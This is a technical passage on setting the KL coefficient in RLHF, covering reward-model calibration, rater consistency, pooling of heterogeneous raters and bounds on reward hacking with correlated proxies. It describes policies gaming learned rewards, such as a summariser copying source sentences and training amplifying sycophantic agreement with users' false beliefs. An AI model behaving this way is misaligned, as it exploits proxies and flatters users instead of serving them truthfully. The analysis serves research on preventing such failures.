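where W is the part of the learned reward that is uncorrelated with the true one. W averages zero under π_ref, but a trained policy may favour responses where it is high. The Cauchy–Schwarz inequality limits how high its average can go, to the square root of

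χ²(π ‖ π_ref) = E_π[π/π_ref] − 1.

This is the chi-squared divergence, another measure of how far the policy has moved. Taking the average of P under π and rearranging gives

E_π[U] ≥ (1/ρ)(E_π[P] − √(1 − ρ²) √χ²).

The left side is the improvement in true reward over the reference policy. Laidlaw and colleagues maximise the expression in brackets, so their penalty on √χ² has weight √(1 − ρ²), multiplied by the learned reward's standard deviation if that reward has not been rescaled.

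Liu, Sun and Zheng (2026), in *Robust Optimization for Mitigating Reward Hacking with Correlated Proxies*, instead look for the policy that does best under the worst true reward consistent with ρ. That worst case is

ρE_π[P] − √(1 − ρ²) √(χ² − E_π[P]²).

The second square root contains a subtraction because the adversary can't change how the true reward varies with P. Dividing by ρ gives the penalty a weight of √(1 − ρ²)/ρ, which is 0.48 for ρ = 0.9 and 1.73 for ρ = 0.5. The weights from Laidlaw and colleagues for the same values of ρ are 0.44 and 0.87. All four numbers multiply the square root of a chi-squared term, so a developer can't use them as values of β.

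Both bounds are very cautious. Suppose the new policy always gives one response that π_ref gives once in a thousand times. The KL divergence is only 6.9, but √χ² is 31.6. With ρ = 0.9, either bound guarantees an improvement only if the response's learned reward is at least 13.8 standard deviations above average. The best of a thousand normally distributed scores is usually a little over 3 standard deviations above average, and ρ would have to be about 0.995 to guarantee an improvement at that level.

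In their RLHF experiment, Laidlaw and colleagues used a larger reward model as the true reward. The reference policy scored 16.37, and training without a penalty lowered this to 9.16. With the best coefficient for each penalty, KL regularisation reached 16.81 and chi-squared regularisation 16.94. That difference is smaller than the variation between KL runs (a standard deviation of 0.27), so the results better support the finding that either penalty prevented the collapse. This doesn't contradict Gao and colleagues, who compared policies at equal KL divergence, whereas the unpenalised policy here could keep moving away from the reference policy. Laidlaw and colleagues had a formula for the penalty but still tuned it on outcomes, trying chi-squared coefficients across four orders of magnitude.

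Correlation and rationality measure different kinds of reliability. If raters are noisy but unbiased and their labels are unlimited, the ideal reward model learns r = κu + c(x). For any one prompt, this reward correlates perfectly with u whenever κ > 0. So ρ = 1 and the penalty falls to zero, while matching still sets β = 1.

With limited data, rater noise does lower ρ. Suppose the true logit rewards have a standard deviation of 1 and the learned rewards contain independent errors with a standard deviation of 0.5. Then ρ is about 0.89, and √(1 − ρ²)/ρ equals 0.5, the ratio of error to signal. A hundred times as many labels would cut the standard deviation of the errors to about 0.05 and lower the weight in proportion. This agrees with the case for averaging, but only for errors that more labels can remove.

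### Why shared bias is not a temperature

A bias that most raters share lowers ρ and persists. Suppose a user states a false belief, and raters choose an answer that agrees with it over an accurate correction 60% of the time. As in the Linda problem, κ can't account for the mistake, because even random choices would favour the agreeing answer only half the time. The reward model will instead give the agreeing answer the higher reward.

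*How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy* proves what training then does. Let g be any measurable feature of a response, such as 1 if it endorses the user's false belief and 0 if it doesn't. Under the optimal policy, the average of g changes by

E_π*[g] − E_ref[g] = Cov_ref(g, exp(r/β))/E_ref[exp(r/β)].

Training therefore amplifies any feature that correlates with the exponentiated reward under the reference policy, whether raters value that feature on reflection or it merely influences their choices.

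Suppose π_ref agrees with the false belief half the time, and every agreeing answer has a reward log 1.5 higher than every correction, which matches the raters' 60%. By the same arithmetic as in the geometry problem, the trained policy agrees 60% of the time at β = 1 and 98% of the time at β = 0.1. Even at β = 10 it agrees 51% of the time, and no positive β brings the rate below 50%. A larger coefficient limits the damage from this error, but it also limits the improvement from correct rewards.

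Lowering β can even turn a decrease in agreement into an increase. Suppose all corrections have a reward of 1, while 99% of the agreeing answers have a reward of 0 and the other 1% have a reward of 4. If π_ref agrees half the time, the trained policy agrees 36% of the time at β = 1 but 81% of the time at β = 0.5. Corrections have the higher average reward in both cases, but at the lower coefficient a few overrated answers dominate the average of exp(r/β) for agreeing answers. On the engineering view, β is meant to guard against this kind of error, which the raters' overall consistency would not reveal.

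The paper also measured how often real reward models favour agreement. For each question with a false belief attached, the researchers generated 64 responses that agreed with the belief and 64 that corrected it, then scored them with public reward models. On roughly 30% to 40% of the prompts, the agreeing responses had the higher average score. With best-of-n sampling, larger samples made the selected answers more sycophantic on those prompts and less sycophantic on the rest.

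The paper's proposed remedy changes the reward and leaves β alone. It subtracts just enough from the reward of agreeing answers to stop training from making them more common. In the example with the 60% preference, that amount is log 1.5, or about 0.41, at every value of β. The correction needs a reliable detector of agreement with false beliefs, and the paper does not test it in training. (Developers can also look for biased labels one at a time.)

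Shared bias is also a problem for the engineering view, because a developer who tunes β on outcomes needs someone to judge them. Ziegler and colleagues met this problem when they trained a summarisation policy that learned to copy whole sentences from the source. Of the sentences in its summaries, 71% were copied for Reddit posts and 98% for news articles. Raters preferred its Reddit summaries to the human-written references 96% of the time. Ziegler and colleagues suspected that the raters were checking for copying as a quick way to confirm accuracy. If so, choosing the β with the highest win rate among those raters would have favoured more copying, and only a different set of judges could have shown that the policy was copying too much.

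## What units the learned reward is in

The matching rule sets β = 1 for a logit reward. This assumes, for example, that raters choose the higher-scoring response three times in four when the reward gap is 1.10, which a developer can check. If they choose it nine times in ten, the gap is too small, and a policy trained with β = 1 will shift the odds between the two responses by a smaller factor than the raters' choice odds.

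### What comparisons leave open

Comparisons determine only the product of κ and the utility gap. Pitis argues that this makes tuning both the reward's scale and the KL coefficient redundant. The best policy depends only on their ratio, so searching over both covers the same policies as searching over one.

The matching rule depends only on the product κu. Developers need κ itself if their reward is in utility units, or if they want to know whether raters who split 55 to 45 are careless or see little difference between the responses. They need outside information to estimate κ.

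One source is a task with known utilities. *The Effect of Modeling Human Rationality Level on Learning Rewards* (Ghosal, Zurek and colleagues, 2022) simulated raters giving feedback in grid worlds, where the reward depended on the colours of the squares. It estimated κ from feedback on four known rewards, with five queries each, then used the estimate to infer an unknown reward. When the raters were noisy, the estimate worked much better than assuming κ = 1, and about as well as knowing the true κ. Overestimating κ did more harm than underestimating it. If a rater mistakenly picks an option that is 2 units worse, the probability of that choice under the true reward is 12% at κ = 1 but about 1 in 22,000 at κ = 5, so a learner that assumes κ = 5 will nearly rule out the true reward.

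This method works only if κ is the same in the calibration task and the real one. Ghosal and colleagues themselves expect people to be noisier when giving some kinds of feedback than others, so a κ measured on coloured squares may not apply to medical advice.

Raters can also state how much better one response is. In *Beyond Ordinal Preferences*, Whitfill and Slocum (2025) asked raters how much they would pay to replace one response with the other. They released 25,000 such judgments, and raters reported that each took about 6–10% longer than an ordinary comparison. If the amounts measure utility, we can calculate κ from how often raters choose each response. For example, if raters choose the better response 3 times out of 4 when they value the difference at $2, κ is 0.55 per dollar.

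A single κ may not fit every comparison, however. Whitfill and Slocum point out that raters will almost always prefer a response without an obvious spelling mistake to one with it, and accurate health information to dangerous advice. Suppose avoiding the spelling mistake is worth 0.2 units and avoiding the dangerous advice is worth 100, and raters choose correctly 99% of the time in both cases. Then κ is about 23 for the spelling mistake and 0.05 for the health advice. Log odds measure how reliably people can tell which response is better, which need not match how much the difference matters.

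In one experiment, a model trained on stated amounts of money predicted held-out amounts with 56% less squared error than a model trained on choices. Part of that advantage may come from the units, since the model trained on choices learned log odds and the test was in money.

People tend to decide faster when their preference is strong, so response times can serve as a cheaper signal of preference strength. *Enhancing Preference-based Linear Bandits via Human Response Time* (2024) found them most useful for strong preferences, where choices are nearly unanimous and give little information about how much more people prefer one option. *ResponseRank* uses the same signal to train reward models. But a choice may be slow only because the responses were long.

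*Attention Limited Reward Learning* (2026) proves that the ambiguity can extend to the ranking of responses. In its model, raters pay limited attention to the responses and also lean towards a default, which might be the longer answer. The log odds of choosing y1 over y2 are then a(u1 − u2) + η, where a is the rater's attention and η is the pull of the default. Odds of 3 to 1 for y1 fit an attentive rater (a = 1) who has no default and finds y1 better by 1.10. They fit equally well a rater with the same attention who finds y1 worse by 1 but has a default of 2.10 towards it. More comparisons of the same kind can't distinguish the two raters. Matching gives the same policy in both cases, which is a defect if the policy shouldn't copy the second rater's default.

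### Computing a matched coefficient

To find the matched coefficient, a developer needs the calibration factor s, which converts the reward model's gaps into the log odds of raters' choices. The procedure has four steps:

1. Collect comparisons that the reward model did not see in training, with several raters judging each pair.
2. Compute the reward gap Δr for each pair, after any rescaling that reinforcement learning will apply.
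3. Find the s that makes the observed choices most probable, if raters prefer y1 with probability σ(sΔr).
4. Set β = 1/s.

If multiplying the learned reward r by s makes it a calibrated logit reward, then training on r with β = 1/s gives the same optimal policy as training on sr with β = 1. Suppose the reward model gives a gap of 2.0 to pairs on which raters split 75 to 25. That gap predicts a split of 88 to 12, so the model is overconfident. The raters' odds are 3 to 1, and the natural logarithm of 3 is 1.10, so s = 1.10/2.0 = 0.55 and β = 1/0.55 = 1.8. Training on r with β = 1 would shift the policy's odds by 7.4 to 1 instead of 3 to 1.

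Estimating β doesn't take many labels. With 1,000 independent judgments on pairs like these, the 95% interval for β runs from about 1.6 to 2.1. With 100 judgments, it runs from about 1.3 to 3.1.

*From Soft Targets to Reward Signals* (2026) performs essentially this fit on 11,026 pairs and tests the result on 11,535 others. It divides the gap by a fitted temperature instead of multiplying it by s, so the fitted temperature would itself be the matched β. This temperature corrects the reward model's scale and is not the raters' temperature T. *WildReward* (2026) fits a multiplier and also adds a constant to the gap. For matching, a developer should leave out the constant, because swapping the two responses has to turn a probability of 75% into 25%, and an added constant breaks that symmetry.

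One label per pair is enough to estimate s, but repeated labels show whether s means the same thing for every pair. Suppose the reward model gives 100 pairs the same gap, and raters choose the higher-scoring response 75% of the time overall. They might split 3 to 1 on every pair, or all agree on half the pairs and split evenly on the rest. One label per pair can't distinguish these cases. In the second case, the fitted β shifts the policy by 3 to 1 on every pair, which is wrong for all of them.

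The fit also assumes that log odds rise in proportion to the reward gap. If gaps of 2 and 4 correspond to choice rates of 75% and 80%, s is 0.55 for the first and 0.35 for the second. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to System 1 Models* (2026) describes isotonic regression, which can fit any rising curve from scores to win rates. Changing β only multiplies every gap by the same factor. Sometimes no rescaling of the scores will work, because, as Bai and colleagues note, if A beats B by a calibrated gap of 2 and B beats C by another 2, raters may still prefer A to C less strongly than a gap of 4 implies.

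### How well calibrated reward models are

Bai and colleagues provide the best evidence that a matched coefficient can be close to 1. They plotted how often their reward models ranked pairs correctly against the probability implied by the reward gap. Models trained only on helpfulness comparisons were very well calibrated. Those trained on both helpfulness and harmlessness were slightly underconfident, which puts s a little above 1 and the matched β a little below 1. But they had discarded every comparison in which the crowdworker expressed only the weakest available preference. With those comparisons included, the choices would probably be closer to even and the matched β somewhat larger.

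The results look worse in *Diverging Preferences* (Zhang, Wang and colleagues, 2024), which tested reward models on MultiPref, a dataset with four annotators per pair. When most annotators called a pair a tie, the public reward model Skywork still gave the response it scored higher an average 76% chance of winning, compared with 84% when no annotator rejected the majority's choice.

Zhang and colleagues also trained Bradley–Terry models. The predictions of the model trained on majority verdicts averaged 66% on ties and 79% on agreed pairs, while those of the model trained on every individual label averaged 58% and 67%. The second model is closer to 50% on ties but looks underconfident where annotators agreed. Some of that shortfall is expected, since four annotators can agree by chance. Still, no single s could fix both errors, because a larger s moves every prediction away from 50% and a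 smaller s moves them all towards it.

The error can also depend on which language model wrote the response. *CHARM* (2025) compared the win rates implied by reward scores with those from Chatbot Arena, a website where people choose between two language models' answers. The reward models overvalued some language models' answers. Multiplying every gap by s can't correct this, because the correction requires subtracting from the overvalued models' scores.

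Some published calibration figures come from comparing a reward model's confidence with benchmark labels that mark one response as better, not with the rate at which people choose that response. On this measure, *WildReward* reports an average calibration error below 3%, and *Learning Ordinal Probabilistic Reward from Preferences* (2026) reports errors from 5% to 27% for three models. If raters choose the better response 75% of the time, a model can be 95% confident and well calibrated on the benchmark while overstating the odds that a rater chooses that response more than sixfold. *InfAlign* (2024) calls reward models "typically miscalibrated", but there the word means that a response's score differs from its rank among the reference policy's responses.

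Sun, Shen and Ton (2024), in *Rethinking Bradley-Terry Models in Preference-Based Reward Modeling*, question whether a reward model needs calibrated units, arguing that it only has to rank responses correctly because any increasing transformation of the reward keeps the best response on top. Correct ranking is enough for a developer who samples several responses and keeps the best, but training with a KL penalty also depends on the size of the reward differences. If the KL coefficient stays fixed, tripling every reward preserves the ranking but cubes the factor by which training shifts the odds between two responses.

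β may also help correct a miscalibrated reward. Xiao, Li and colleagues (2024), in *On the Algorithmic Bias of Aligning Large Language Models with RLHF*, concede that reward models often overfit their comparisons, and that a β other than 1 may then help as "a calibration parameter for the reward", because r/β can be closer to the true reward than r is.

This concession supports a β above 1 when a reward model's gaps are too large, as in the example with s = 0.55, but it gives little support to the small values that developers commonly use. Miscalibration could justify β = 0.1 only if s were 10, so that pairs the reward model predicts will split 53 to 47 actually split 75 to 25. Bai and colleagues found only slight underconfidence, far less than this would require.

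### Steps that change the units

Several common steps in training change the scale of the reward or of the penalty. The table starts from a calibrated logit reward, whose matched coefficient is 1, and applies each step separately.

| Step | Effect on reward gaps | Matched β afterwards |
|---|---|---|
| Subtract a mean | None | 1 |
| Divide by a standard deviation of 2.5 | 2.5 times smaller | 0.4 |
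| Clip rewards at 3 | Smaller or zero above 3 | No single value |
| Train the reward model with a margin of 1 | 1.10 becomes 1.78, and 2.20 becomes 3.10 | 1.6 for the first gap, 1.4 for the second |
| Divide by the standard deviation of each prompt's group | Varies by prompt | That standard deviation's inverse |
| Average the KL penalty over 200 tokens | None, but the penalty is 200 times smaller | 200 |

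Subtracting a mean is harmless. Ouyang and colleagues do it so that the answers written by their labelers average zero.

Dividing the reward by a standard deviation is also harmless if the developer divides β by the same number and that number stays fixed. Some training code keeps updating the standard deviation, which changes the reward's units during training. If the spread of rewards halves as the policy settles down, the same gap between raw rewards becomes twice as large after division, and the same β restrains the policy half as strongly.

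Clipping rewards at 3 gives responses that scored 3.5 and 5 the same reward, although raters would prefer the second 82% of the time. Changing β cannot restore that difference.

A margin loss changes the units while the reward model is still learning. *Act-Adaptive Margin* (2025) gives the motive, which is that the ordinary loss treats all pairs alike however much their quality differs. A typical margin loss replaces −log σ(Δr) with −log σ(Δr − m), so the winning response has to lead by more than m before the loss becomes small. If raters choose y1 with probability p, the best gap d now satisfies

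p σ(m − d) = (1 − p) σ(m + d).

At m = 0 this gives the log odds, as before. At m = 1 the reward gap is 1.62 times the log odds for a 3-to-1 split and 1.41 times the log odds for a 9-to-1 split, so no single β can exactly undo the change. Developers who set a larger m for pairs in which raters called one response "much better" also move the reward away from log odds and towards stated strength of preference.

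Group relative policy optimization (GRPO), a reinforcement learning algorithm that DeepSeek introduced, samples a group of responses to each prompt. It subtracts the group's mean reward from each response's reward and divides the result by the group's standard deviation. In a group of two, the better response gets +1 and the worse one −1, whether raters would split 51 to 49 or 99 to 1. This removes the reward's overall scale and the differences in spread between prompts. The effect on β depends on when the KL penalty is applied. If the developer subtracts the penalty from the reward before dividing, the division rescales both by the same factor. The original GRPO adds the penalty to the loss separately, so the division rescales only the reward.

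The scale of the penalty depends on whether the code sums or averages it over tokens. The log probability of a response is a sum over its tokens, so the KL divergence in the formula for the optimal policy is also a sum. Ouyang and colleagues apply the penalty at each token, which adds up to the same total. If the code instead averages the penalty over the L tokens of a response but keeps the full reward, it divides the effective coefficient by L. With β = 1, the effective coefficient is then 0.005 for a 200-token response and 0.0025 for a 400-token response, so longer responses can drift further from the reference policy for the same penalty. If the code averages the reward term over tokens as well, the two changes cancel.

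### What agreement rates reveal

Developers publish agreement rates more often than calibration curves. The conversion that turned 68% agreement into 80% accuracy works for any agreement rate A, if all pairs are equally hard and all raters equally accurate. Solving A = p² + (1 − p)² for the accuracy p gives

p = ½[1 + √(2A − 1)].

Ouyang and colleagues report agreement of 72.6% among the labelers who produced their training data and 77.3% among a separate group. Bai and colleagues report about 63% between Anthropic's researchers and its crowdworkers. Later papers sometimes confuse these figures. Xiao and colleagues, for example, swap them, attributing the 37% disagreement to Ouyang and colleagues and the 23% to Bai and colleagues. By the formula, 63% agreement means p = 0.755 and choice odds of 3.1 to 1, 73% means p = 0.84 and odds of about 5 to 1, and 77% means p = 0.87 and odds of nearly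 7 to 1.

The formula doesn't fit the 63% figure well, because researchers and crowdworkers may not be equally reliable. If the researchers chose the better response 90% of the time, the crowdworkers would need to choose it only 66% of the time to produce that figure, which is odds of about 2 to 1.

Pairs also differ in difficulty, so converting an average agreement rate into odds can mislead. *Learning to summarize from human feedback* (Stiennon et al., 2020) reports that agreement between researchers ranged from about 65% on the hardest comparisons to 80% on the easiest. Suppose raters choose the better response 99% of the time on half the pairs and guess on the other half. Two raters then agree 74% of the time. The formula converts this to odds of 5.5 to 1, but the real odds are 99 to 1 on the first half and 1 to 1 on the second.

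*Learning to summarize from human feedback* also contains a rough test of how much real pairs vary in difficulty. Taking the majority verdict of three labelers raised their agreement with researchers from 72% to 77%. If all pairs were equally hard and the researchers were as reliable as the labelers, agreement should have risen to 78%. In the half-and-half mixture, it would have risen by only half a percentage point, because extra votes don't help when everyone is guessing. Difficulty therefore seems to vary much less in the paper's dataset than in the mixture.

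Agreement rates are still useful for detecting overconfidence. When difficulty varies, the formula gives an upper bound on how often, on average, raters choose the more popular response. So if two raters agree 73% of the time, a calibrated reward model's average confidence in its favoured response can't exceed 84% across the pairs they rated. Accuracy gives a tighter check, since a calibrated model's average confidence equals its accuracy. Ouyang and colleagues' reward models correctly predicted the choices of the labelers who supplied their training data 72.4% of the time, so the models' average confidence on those choices should also have been about 72%.

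### Calibration after the policy has moved

All these checks use responses like those in the reward model's training data, and Bai and colleagues trust their calibration results only for such responses. They asked crowdworkers to compare snapshots of the policy from different points in training, then checked the votes against the win rates the reward model predicted. The reward model substantially overestimated how much people preferred the later snapshots.

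Part of the error arose because the reward model had scored single replies to existing conversations, whereas the crowdworkers held whole conversations with the models under test. Having the reward model score the crowdworkers' own conversations removed much of the error, but not all of it.

*The Hitchhiker's Guide to System 1 Models* likewise warns that a calibration fitted to earlier checkpoints stops being valid as the policy improves. A developer can refit s on comparisons from the current policy. Bai and colleagues collected such comparisons to retrain their reward models, and updated the policies about once a week for five weeks.

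The new estimate may be very different. Suppose a policy trained with β = 1.8 outscores the reference policy by 4, but raters prefer its responses only 60% of the time. Then s falls from 0.55 to 0.10, and the matched coefficient rises to about 10. If raters come to prefer the reference policy's responses despite their lower scores, s is negative and no positive β matches the raters' choices. The developer then has to retrain the reward model or return to an earlier policy.

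## Annotators who differ in consistency and in taste

With a single calibration factor s, we model all raters as one average rater. But raters in real datasets differ in how careful they are and in what they want from an answer. Differences in care are simpler, so we first assume that all raters share the same utilities and differ only in κ.

### How pooling bends the reward

Say half the raters guess (κ = 0) and the other half have κ = 4. If developers assign raters to pairs at random, the better of two responses with a utility gap of Δu wins with probability

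p = ¼ + ½σ(4Δu).

An ideal reward model learns the log odds of this pooled choice rate. The table's last column gives the KL coefficient at which training on the pooled reward would shift the policy by the careful raters' odds.

| Utility gap | Pooled choice rate | Pooled log odds | Careful raters' log odds | β needed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 69.0% | 0.80 | 2 | 0.40 |
| 1 | 74.1% | 1.05 | 4 | 0.26 |
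| 2 | 75.0% | 1.10 | 8 | 0.14 |

The guessers give the worse response a quarter of all votes however bad it is, so the pooled log odds never exceed ln 3, about 1.10. Changing β rescales every reward gap by the same factor, but each row needs a different factor, so no single β corrects the reward.

The bend is milder if no rater guesses. With half the raters at κ = 1 and half at κ = 4, the pooled log odds rise by 2.5, the average κ, per unit of utility when the utility gap is small. They rise by only 1 when the gap is large, because the less consistent raters make nearly all the mistakes on easy pairs.

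Pooling keeps the ranking of responses by utility. *AI Alignment From Social Choice Perspectives* proves that the fitted reward ranks responses by their Borda score, which is how often a response beats a randomly drawn competitor. For every rater who isn't guessing, a response with higher utility is more likely to beat any given competitor, so it also has a higher Borda score.

This depends on assigning raters to comparisons at random. Suppose A is 2 units better than C and B is 1 unit better than C, but only guessers compare A with C and only careful raters compare B with C. A then beats C half the time while B beats C 98% of the time, so the reward model ranks B above A.

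Even with random assignment, the pooled choices may not fit any consistent scale. For example, if response A is one unit better than B, and B is one unit better than C, the pooled log odds are 1.05 for both A over B and B over C. A reward that fits both must put A 2.10 above C, but the log odds from direct comparisons of A with C are only 1.10. *The Representation-Rationalizability Tradeoff in Reward Learning* states the general condition that a reward can fit all three comparisons only if the log odds of A over B, B over C and C over A sum to zero. Here they sum to about 1, although every rater has the same ranking.

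The fitted reward is therefore a compromise that depends on which pairs the raters judged. If they compared only neighbours (A with B and B with C), A's reward is 2.10 above C's. The gap is 1.48 if they judged all three pairs equally often, and 1.10 if they almost always compared A with C. At β = 1, these gaps would multiply the policy's odds of A over C by 8.2, 4.4 or 3, even though the raters and their opinions are the same in each case.

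A developer who knows that half the raters guess can recover the true gaps by fitting the formula for p instead of the ordinary Bradley–Terry probability. Christiano and colleagues make this kind of correction when they assume that raters answer at random 10% of the time.

### When two raters disagree

When raters differ in accuracy, it can matter who cast which vote. Suppose one rater picks the better response 90% of the time and another 60% of the time. Under the vote-counting rule, a vote from the first rater multiplies the odds that a response is better by 9, and a vote from the second multiplies them by 1.5. If the first rater chooses y1 and the second chooses y2, the odds shift by a factor of 9/1.5 = 6 in favour of y1.

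A pooled reward model gets one vote for each response, fits a gap of zero and shifts the policy by a factor of 1. Changing β raises that factor to a different power, and 1 to any power is still 1. The correction has to come earlier, while the reward model is learning. A developer can give each rater j a separate κ_j and minimise the average of

−log σ(κ_j[u(y_w) − u(y_l)]).

If the two responses differ by one unit of utility, the raters in this example have κ = 2.20 and κ = 0.41. At a reward gap of zero, the slope of this loss is proportional to κ_j, so the more accurate rater's label produces a gradient about 5.4 times as large as the other rater's.

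The resulting reward is in utility units, for which the matching rule sets β = T, but every rater has a different T. In the pool where half the raters guess, β = 0.25 imitates a careful rater and β = 0.5 imitates a rater with the average κ of 2. Imitating a guesser would mean not training at all. The careful rater seems the best one to imitate, since all the raters want the same thing. But by the same reasoning, an imaginary, even more careful rater would be better, and β would fall towards zero. When raters differ only in consistency, it is hard to justify stopping at any particular level of noise under the matching rule.

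### Estimating each rater's consistency

*Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2026) describes rater-specific rationality parameters as a common way to model such differences. Using one rationality parameter, κ, for everybody overestimates the rationality of careless raters and underestimates that of careful ones. Ghosal and colleagues found that overestimation is more harmful, and they also show why underestimation does little harm. If a rater never errs, the true reward is among the best-fitting ones whatever κ the learner assumes, so setting κ too low mostly makes the learner less confident.

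Ghosal and colleagues also ran a study with seven people in a grid world. Estimating κ helped when participants demonstrated a route with slippery controls. It made little difference for comparisons, which participants answered almost perfectly. Comparing chatbot answers is much harder, so estimating κ could help more there, but the study didn't test this.

Another approach is to send each question to the rater who is best at it. Daniels-Koch and Freedman (2022), in *The Expertise Problem*, simulated four teachers with different areas of expertise and trained agents on their comparisons in two control tasks. Always asking the most expert teacher, rather than a random one, raised the average final reward over five runs from 396 to 756 for balancing a pole on a cart and from 259 to 890 for making a two-legged figure walk. The standard deviations in the pole task were above 330, so only the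 walking result is clear.

The algorithm in this experiment had access to the teachers' true expertise. *Dual Active Learning for Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2024) selects both the conversation to label and the teacher to ask, and it also focuses on the case where each teacher's rationality is known. A developer would have to estimate that rationality. Sending questions to experts also means that raters are not assigned at random, so a reward model that then ignores κ could misrank responses, as in the example where only guessers compared A with C.

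Liu, Lu and Sun (2025), in *Uncertainty Quantification for Large Language Model Reward Learning under Heterogeneous Human Feedback*, estimate κ and the reward together. They use one reward for all raters and make κ a function of information about the rater, such as age or gender. Their algorithm alternates between updating the reward with κ held fixed and updating κ with the reward held fixed. Comparisons alone don't set the units, so they fix one part of the function for κ in advance. Their model also allows a negative κ for raters who tend to choose the worse response.

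However, demographic information may be a poor guide to individual raters. *PEBS* (Raj, 2026) studied PRISM, a dataset of conversations and ratings from about 1,500 people in 75 countries. For each rater, it fitted a line that predicts the rater's own scores, on a scale of 0 to 100, from a shared reward model's scores. Six characteristics, including age, education and political orientation, explained almost none of the differences between these lines. Only the effect of gender on the height of the line survived a correction for multiple tests, and it explained 1.8% of the variance.

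Raj instead estimates a separate line for each rater and shrinks it towards the population average. If τ² is the variance of the true slopes across raters and V is the sampling variance of one rater's estimated slope, the estimate gets weight

τ²/(τ² + V),

and the population average gets the rest. A rater with few labels has a large V and so stays close to the average. For 1,394 PRISM raters, this reduced the error in predicting held-out scores by 8.58% compared with one line for everyone. Separate lines without shrinkage reduced it by 7.02%. On PluriHarms, a dataset of harm ratings, the reduction from shrinkage was 9.66%.

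These gains are weaker evidence about κ than they may seem, because much of the improvement comes from adjusting the height of each rater's line, which cancels when the same rater compares two responses. A rater's consistency depends on the slope of the line relative to the scatter around it. A steep slope alone doesn't prove consistency, because some people use more of the scale. On PRISM comparisons, the Bradley–Terry loss fell by 5.7%, but a minority of users accounted for the gain and the median pair hardly changed. The share of pairs ranked correctly stayed at 68.3%, because the correction only stretches and shifts each rater's scores, which leaves their order unchanged.

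Raj also reports a test with PPO in which the reward collapsed at KL divergences of 1 and above with the uncorrected scores but not with the corrected ones. This is some evidence that differences between raters affect how far a policy can safely move. But with reward models trained on ratings of coherence, the method increased the error for two of three Llama models.

### Learning a distribution of κ

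*MixDPO* (Imai, Heydari and colleagues, 2026) models differences in consistency without identifying individual raters. Ordinary DPO predicts that raters prefer the winning response with probability σ(bΔ). Here Δ is how much training has changed the log odds between the two responses, and b is a single coefficient that combines the KL coefficient with the raters' κ. MixDPO instead draws b from a distribution, averages the predicted probability over the draws, and learns the distribution along with the policy.

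With the right distribution, this average reproduces the pooled choice rates in the table above, so the method can correct the distortion in the scale. It can't recover the net shift of 6 from the two raters who disagreed, because it applies the same distribution to every label and their votes still cancel. It also can't determine what the KL coefficient should be, because the comparisons fix the shape of the distribution but not its mean.

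Imai and colleagues trained two small models on three preference datasets and report an aggregate improvement of 11.2 points over DPO for Pythia-2.8B. The largest gains came where the learned distribution was widest. The distribution collapsed to nearly a single value where preferences were homogeneous, as it should.

On PRISM, the method also gave larger preference margins, averaged across demographic groups. A preference margin is the difference between the log probabilities that the policy gives to the preferred and rejected responses. This result is harder to interpret, since any sharper policy tends to have larger margins. A supporter of matching would want to know whether the margins were the right size.

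### When people want different things

Now let the utilities differ as well. When utility gaps are small, the pooled log odds of y1 over y2 are approximately the average of

κ_i[u_i(y1) − u_i(y2)]

over all raters i. Ordinary pooling therefore weights each person's utility by their κ, and consistent people count for more.

For example, suppose half the raters have κ = 4 and find y1 better by 0.1, while the other half have κ = 1 and find y2 better by 0.2. Then y2 has higher average utility, but y1 wins 52.4% of comparisons. Giving consistent raters more influence would be sensible if everyone wanted the same thing, but it is much harder to justify when tastes differ. People may choose inconsistently because they are tired or reading in a second language, and neither makes their preferences less important.

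Removing inconsistent raters has a similar effect. *RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences* (Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues, 2026) found that filtering out the most inconsistent annotators reversed the majority's judgment of harm on 18.6% of prompts and moved average ratings by 13.2 points on a 100-point scale. If those annotators had been guessing evenly, removing them would usually have widened the majorities rather than reversing them. They seem to have leaned in a particular direction, so filtering changed both the noise and the opinions in the data.

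When utility gaps are large, pooling has the opposite fault. A person who finds one response vastly better has only slightly more influence than a person who finds it clearly better, because both choose it almost every time.

Gölz, Haghtalab and Yang (2025), in *Distortion of AI Alignment*, measure how much this can reduce average utility. They assume all users have the same κ, which they write as β, and utilities between 0 and 1. A method's distortion is the worst-case ratio of the highest average utility any permitted policy could reach to the average utility of the policy the method produces. A distortion of 2 means users may get only half the average utility that was possible, even with unlimited comparisons.

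If each user makes only one comparison, no method can guarantee a distortion below

(κ/2) × (1 + e^(−κ))/(1 − e^(−κ)).

This is the steepest slope of the choice curve divided by its average slope between a gap of 0 and a gap of 1. If choice rates rose in a straight line with utility gaps, averaging them would reveal average utility, and the ratio would be 1. The curve is almost straight over this range when κ is small, but when κ is large it rises quickly and then flattens, so votes reveal little about how strongly people feel. Kaufmann and colleagues point out that a rater's errors carry information about the size of a preference, and the same applies here to a whole population.

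In an example with κ = 5, 20% of annotators value response A at 1 and every other response at 0, while the remaining 80% value A at 0 and every other response at 0.1. The minority almost always chooses A over another response, and the majority's choices are close to even, so A wins almost exactly half of its comparisons. Every other response also wins about half, so the vote totals don't distinguish A from the rest. Yet A has an average utility of 0.20, compared with 0.08 for each of the others.

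Nash learning from human feedback achieves the best possible bound. It looks for a policy that no other policy within the same KL divergence of π_ref would beat in more than half of comparisons. Those other policies include the one with the highest average utility, so the Nash policy must at least tie with it, which limits how much lower the Nash policy's average utility can be. RLHF doesn't make this direct comparison, and its guarantee is weaker.

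| κ | Better response chosen at a gap of 1 | Worst case for Nash learning | Upper bound for RLHF with no KL limit |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 73% | 1.08 | 1.17 |
| 5 | 99.3% | 2.53 | 6.42 |
| 10 | 99.995% | 5.00 | 25.0 |

Gölz and colleagues use a three-response example to prove that RLHF's distortion can grow exponentially in κ when there is a KL limit. We can illustrate their construction with κ = 10. Nearly all users value A at 0.1, B at 0 and C at 1, while 3 in 10,000 value B at 1 and both A and C at 0. Almost every comparison includes C, which nearly always wins. But the minority's votes let B beat C slightly more often than A does (0.035% of the time compared with 0.027%), so the reward model ranks B above A. If π_ref almost never produces C, a policy that must stay near π_ref can only choose between A and B. RLHF may choose B, although A has more than 300 times B's average utility.

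The KL coefficient matters a lot in this example. The reward gap between B and A is only 0.23. If π_ref gives the two equally often, a policy with β = 1 gives B about 56% of the time and keeps a little under half of the available utility. With β = 0.01, it gives B practically every time and keeps almost none of the utility.

These are worst cases, and the exponential one requires raters to compare responses that the reference policy rarely produces. Gölz and colleagues leave open how badly RLHF can do when the compared responses are sampled from π_ref, as they often are. Their guarantee for Nash learning is only relative to policies with the same or lower KL divergence, so it holds at every β and doesn't help in choosing one.

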